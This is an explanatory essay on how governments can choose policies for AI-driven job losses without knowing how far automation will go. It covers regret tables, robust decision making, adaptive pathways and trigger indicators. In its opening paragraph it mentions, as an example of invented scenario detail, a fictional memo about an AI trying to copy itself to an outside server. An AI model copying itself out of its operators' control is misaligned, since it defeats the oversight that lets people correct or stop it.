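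Tetlock's result is a reason for caution about AI scenarios, which contain a lot of invented detail. Take-Off includes a leaked memo about an AI trying to copy itself to an outside server, and CFG's stories have fictional companies with their own share prices and staff disputes. Readers can still overestimate how likely each scenario is when it comes without a probability, and the mistake is harder to notice. Someone who gives each of five mutually exclusive futures a 30 per cent chance may never add them up and find that the total is 150 per cent.

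A reasonable compromise is to assign probabilities across the range of capabilities but not to the stories. If the authors define the boundaries between slower, continued and much faster progress, the three exclude one another and their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, for example, thought rapid progress much less likely than slow or moderate progress. The survey's definitions differ from the British ones, but the answers suggest that a minister should not treat the three as equally likely. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for the next 36 months, similarly weighs three projections of how fast AI will advance.

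A minister who knows only the odds of each scenario still cannot tell whether a decision could change those odds. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts alongside scenarios, such as forecasts of how AI capabilities would develop under different levels of investment.

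## How can policy be chosen without knowing the ceiling?

A government that has several scenarios but no agreed odds for them can still ask how badly each of its plans would turn out in each scenario. *Robust decision making* is a systematic way to do this. Analysts who use it look for a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is not the best one for the future they think most likely.

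### Regret, with invented numbers

Suppose a government is choosing between three plans for workers who lose jobs to AI. It can expand retraining, set up income support that it can scale up quickly if job losses mount, or start paying every adult a full basic income now. The table uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units, for the loss to the country, which includes both the money a plan wastes and the hardship it fails to prevent.

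| Plan | Modest automation | Substantial automation | Extreme automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Scalable income support | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Full basic income now | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Retraining is cheap and nearly sufficient if AI changes little, but under extreme automation there are too few jobs to retrain for. A plan's *regret* is its loss minus the smallest loss any of the plans would bring in the same future. Under extreme automation, retraining has a loss of 20 and the smallest loss is 5, so retraining has a regret of 15.

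| Plan | Regret if modest | Regret if substantial | Regret if extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Scalable income support | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Full basic income now | 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would choose scalable support, and it needs no probabilities to do so. If it has probabilities, the choice can change. With probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent for modest, substantial and extreme automation, retraining has the lowest expected loss, at 1.7 against 2.3 for scalable support. With 60, 30 and 10 per cent, scalable support has the lowest, at 3.2 against 4.1 for retraining. The basic income has the highest expected loss in both cases.

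Compared with scalable support, retraining costs 1 unit less in the modest case, 1 more in the substantial case and 12 more in the extreme case. Scalable support is therefore better than retraining once the chance of extreme automation passes 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent, however the rest of the probability is divided. It also stays better than the basic income at least until that chance passes 50 per cent. So two ministers who put the chance at 10 and 40 per cent should both choose scalable support, even though they disagree a great deal about the future.

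### Testing plans against thousands of futures

Lempert and colleagues worked through a much larger version of this in 2003. Their problem was how to keep the world economy growing through the 21st century without ruining the environment. They used a simple computer model of a rich North and a poor South to generate thousands of futures, with different rates of economic growth, costs of cutting pollution and limits to what nature could absorb. They also scored every plan on four measures, because people disagree about how much the South and the environment should count. The work went in four stages:

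1. They tested 16 fixed plans, which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by set amounts. Every one failed badly in a wide range of futures on at least one measure. Mild plans did too little when growth outran clean technology, and a crash programme wasted money when the problem would have solved itself.
2. They tried plans that set a pollution target and let policymakers adjust their efforts to meet it. One of these looked good until the computer searched for the future in which it did worst. Cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much there as it had in the past, and meeting the target wrecked the South's economy.
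3. They added a "safety valve", which relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost passed 1 per cent of output. This plan had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures.
4. They worked out how likely those 51 futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any other future, which would give the 51 a combined chance of a little under a fifth.

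Analysts usually ask experts for probabilities and then calculate the best plan. In this approach the probabilities come last, and decision-makers only have to judge whether a group of futures is more or less likely than a stated figure, such as the 1 in 13 above. That figure still depends on the model. When Lempert and colleagues allowed for a sudden leap in clean technology, the ten fell to about five.

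They warn that leaving out a plausible future is a worse mistake than including an impossible one. For example, the model that Korinek and colleagues built for their 2030 scenarios has five main assumptions about AI, so trying ten values of each would give 100,000 futures. But AI does no manual work in any of them. A plan to retrain office workers as electricians might look robust in all 100,000 because none includes robots that can do an electrician's work.

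### Deciding in advance when to change course

A safety valve is a simple case of a plan that changes with events. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a ten-step method for designing such plans, from defining success to monitoring the results. An action's *tipping point* is the set of conditions under which it no longer meets its goal, and its *sell-by date* is when those conditions arrive, which varies by scenario. Planners draw the options like a metro map, where each line is an action that ends at its sell-by date and the interchanges show which other actions are still available.

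They tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in droughts. The goal was to have water shortages no more than once in ten years. They estimated that current policy would meet this goal for about 30 years, and that improving the policy would add about 10 more. Raising the lake's water level by over a metre would be enough until after 2100, but it is expensive, damages shallow habitats, and is probably unnecessary before 2080.

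Their plan therefore starts with using water more efficiently, which people with very different views of government and nature could all accept. Meanwhile, planning rules would keep open the option of raising the lake, and engineers replacing old sluices would build ones that could handle the higher level. The sell-by dates are rough estimates, and later modelling put the current policy's at about 50 years instead of 30.

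The same reasoning works for jobs. Suppose a government considers retraining adequate as long as unemployment among office workers stays below 6 per cent. In Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, the rate passes that level by the start of 2030 only in the extreme one, so retraining would still be adequate then in the other two. The government need not decide today whether to pay a basic income, but it has to decide whether to build the means of paying one.

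The United States lacked such preparation in 2020. Congress wanted to replace the wages of people laid off in the pandemic, but many states' computer systems could not calculate a top-up for each person. Congress instead added $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit, and many low-paid workers received more than they had earned.

### Proposals for AI

*Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) recommended a similar approach for AI three years before the 2030 scenarios. It describes three futures, which are business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five, and gives each a chance of more than 10 per cent. Korinek recommends that governments hold a portfolio of policies instead of planning for one future, and have teams of experts update the odds regularly. The portfolio includes tax reform, a wider safety net and a small basic income that governments can raise if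 wages collapse. A small payment does little for living standards, but it creates the list of recipients and the payment system that a larger one would need.

Income support can grow only if its funding does, and wage taxes are a poor source. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, so a benefit funded from payroll taxes would run short just as demand for it rose sharply. This is one reason to consider taxes and benefits together, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner do in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). They think policies that work across different AI scenarios would be especially valuable.

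Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures depending on how severe job losses are. In what Anthropic calls its 10% scenario, the priority is expanded unemployment insurance, along with help for particular industries and help with basic needs. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, Anthropic expects support to become permanent, but says it is less sure of the right answers. It suggests basic income, public investment funds, ways of sharing ownership, and new taxes, some of which would probably fall on Anthropic itself.

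Economists mostly prefer narrow measures to broad ones. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8 per cent of economists supported retraining for AI, 37.4 per cent a universal basic income and 13.7 per cent a job guarantee, while the public supported both narrow and broad measures. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* also favours targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping ones. The economists' preferences fit their forecasts, because they expect employment to change slowly even if AI progresses rapidly, which would leave time to retrain people.

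Spending on some targeted measures rises automatically as more people need them. *Wage insurance*, for example, pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. Karger and colleagues cite a study of an American scheme by Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), which found that the scheme shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised workers' total earnings by over $18,000. Wage insurance too would stop being useful if automation went far enough, since it pays nothing to people who can't find a job at any wage.

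Governments could also try to influence the technology itself, for example by taxing robots or funding AI that works alongside people. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) argued that this makes sense while redistributing income is costly, but that it becomes less powerful and less desirable as labour's role in the economy declines. The policy therefore works best in futures where AI displaces less labour and workers have less need of it.

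### Choosing what to watch

In 2023 Korinek suggested four kinds of indicator: tests of AI on work tasks, investment in AI, adoption by firms, and data on productivity and jobs. They would probably move in roughly that order if AI transformed the economy. The Bank of England talk gives a similar sequence. Investment and rapid gains in capability come first, then faster progress in other sciences and falling pay for mental work relative to other work, and then rapid economic growth and robots that devalue physical work.

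The first two signs are already visible, but they would also appear before a financial bust or if firms adopted AI slowly, so a government that acted on them alone would risk a false alarm. Unemployment is better evidence of harm to workers, but it rises last. A sensible compromise is to tie cheap preparations to the early signs and expensive payments to the late ones. For example, a government could decide when to build a payment system based on what AI can do, and when to send out money based on how many people are out of work.

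Sarma and colleagues recommend basing each decision on the kind of evidence relevant to it. Security measures should depend on what AI can do, while workforce policy can respond to job losses and changes in productivity as they appear. They propose that planners who assume AGI is a long way off reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

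Both triggers show how hard it is to write a good trigger. If METR's longest time horizon keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. But the 500,000-line program that AI converted to another language would already have taken one person far longer than that, and whether the conversion counts depends on how much human help the trigger allows.

The second trigger is just as ambiguous. By September, AI had a large part in far more than half of code changes at Google DeepMind, but far fewer than half could be made without repeated help from people. Whether the company had passed the one-half threshold therefore depends on which changes count. Outsiders know these figures only because the company published them, and Sarma and colleagues expect competition to make companies reluctant to share such data.

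### What the employment data show

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) reported the best-known early sign of harm. After generative AI spread, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to employment in less exposed ones. The actual fall can be much smaller than the relative one. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10 per cent, for example, the actual fall would be about 4 per cent.

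Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers, one would expect the firms that used it to cut more junior jobs. Karger and colleagues note that the decline may reflect broader changes in demand or in how firms organise work. The Danish result weakens the case that AI caused the decline but does not settle it, because a firm might stop hiring juniors in expectation of AI, or lose business to a competitor that uses it.

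Pay has not fallen either. Steven Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the US economy since late 2022, while wages there had held up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that wages in exposed jobs had risen, possibly in part because firms were employing fewer but more experienced people. If one person on a team earns $100,000 and another earns $50,000, average pay is $75,000. When the junior leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises to $100,000 even though nobody has had a raise.

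We would expect small effects like these at this stage in both a modest future and an extreme one. Unemployment barely differs between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios before 2028. Since employers in their model cut back first by not replacing people who leave, an extreme future could well begin with young people struggling to find a first job. A modest future could begin the same way, with the effects going no further.

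A rough calculation shows that today's data should change estimates of future automation only slightly. Suppose the initial odds of modest, substantial and extreme automation are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Suppose also that the chances of seeing effects as small as today's are 95, 90 and 80 per cent in those three cases (these figures are also invented). The data then lower the chance of extreme automation from 10 per cent to 8.7 per cent. That is still above 1 in 13, or about 7.7 per cent, so scalable support remains the better choice in the example.

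### Triggers that come too late

Waiting for clearer data delays the response. In the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI doubles roughly every 11 months during 2028 and 2029. If a government needed 18 months to set up a new benefit, that share would triple between the trigger and the first payment. Haasnoot and colleagues likewise argue that a trigger for building dykes and sluices has to come before the tipping point by at least as long as the response takes to build. They also warn that a trend can be hard to detect in a measure that varies a lot anyway. This makes river floods a poor early sign of climate change, while slower measures such as sea level and land use show trends more clearly.

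A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. The United States already has one for extending unemployment benefits. Under the basic rule, a state pays up to 13 extra weeks when at least 5 per cent of insured workers are claiming and the rate is at least 20 per cent above its average for the same period in the previous two years. That suits a recession, because recessions are temporary. If AI pushed the rate to 8 per cent and kept it there, the rate would eventually no longer be above its average for previous years, and the extra weeks would stop even though the rate had not fallen. Some states have adopted versions without that comparison. But graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the rate would leave out the group in which the first effects of AI may be appearing.

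In the invented example, delay can reverse the choice. Scalable support loses 8 units under extreme automation if it scales up in time. If delays pushed that loss above 14, its regret in that future would exceed 9, and the basic income would become the plan with the smallest maximum regret. The case for waiting therefore depends on how fast a government can act, which it can test in advance by running a trial payment.

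Lempert and colleagues add that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. A trigger written into law is harder to ignore than a promise to review the evidence. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if the AI company leaders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, and they take this as a reason to hurry.

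### Is a robust plan a weak one?

Scalable support is the best of the three plans only in the substantial case, so a government that chose it would probably later find that another plan would have worked better. If the three cases have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent, the plan with the smallest maximum regret has an expected loss about a third higher than that of retraining. Lempert and colleagues recognise that choosing by maximum regret can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. It can also be undemocratic, because a future that one person fears counts as much as one that a million people fear. This is partly why they end by asking how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify planning for them.

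People with little to lose may reasonably prefer a gamble. Lempert and colleagues give the example of entrepreneurs, who may care more about the few futures with huge gains than about avoiding failure in the rest. A young person choosing a career may be in a similar position, but a government responsible for millions of people's incomes is not.

A plan with a small regret can also end in disaster, because regret only compares it with the other plans on the list. In the safety valve's worst future, even the best available plan left people worse off over the century. Lempert and colleagues respond to this problem by looking for new options. None of the three AI plans in the example changes who owns the machines. If most income came from machines, owning a share of them might protect people better than any benefit that a later government could cut.
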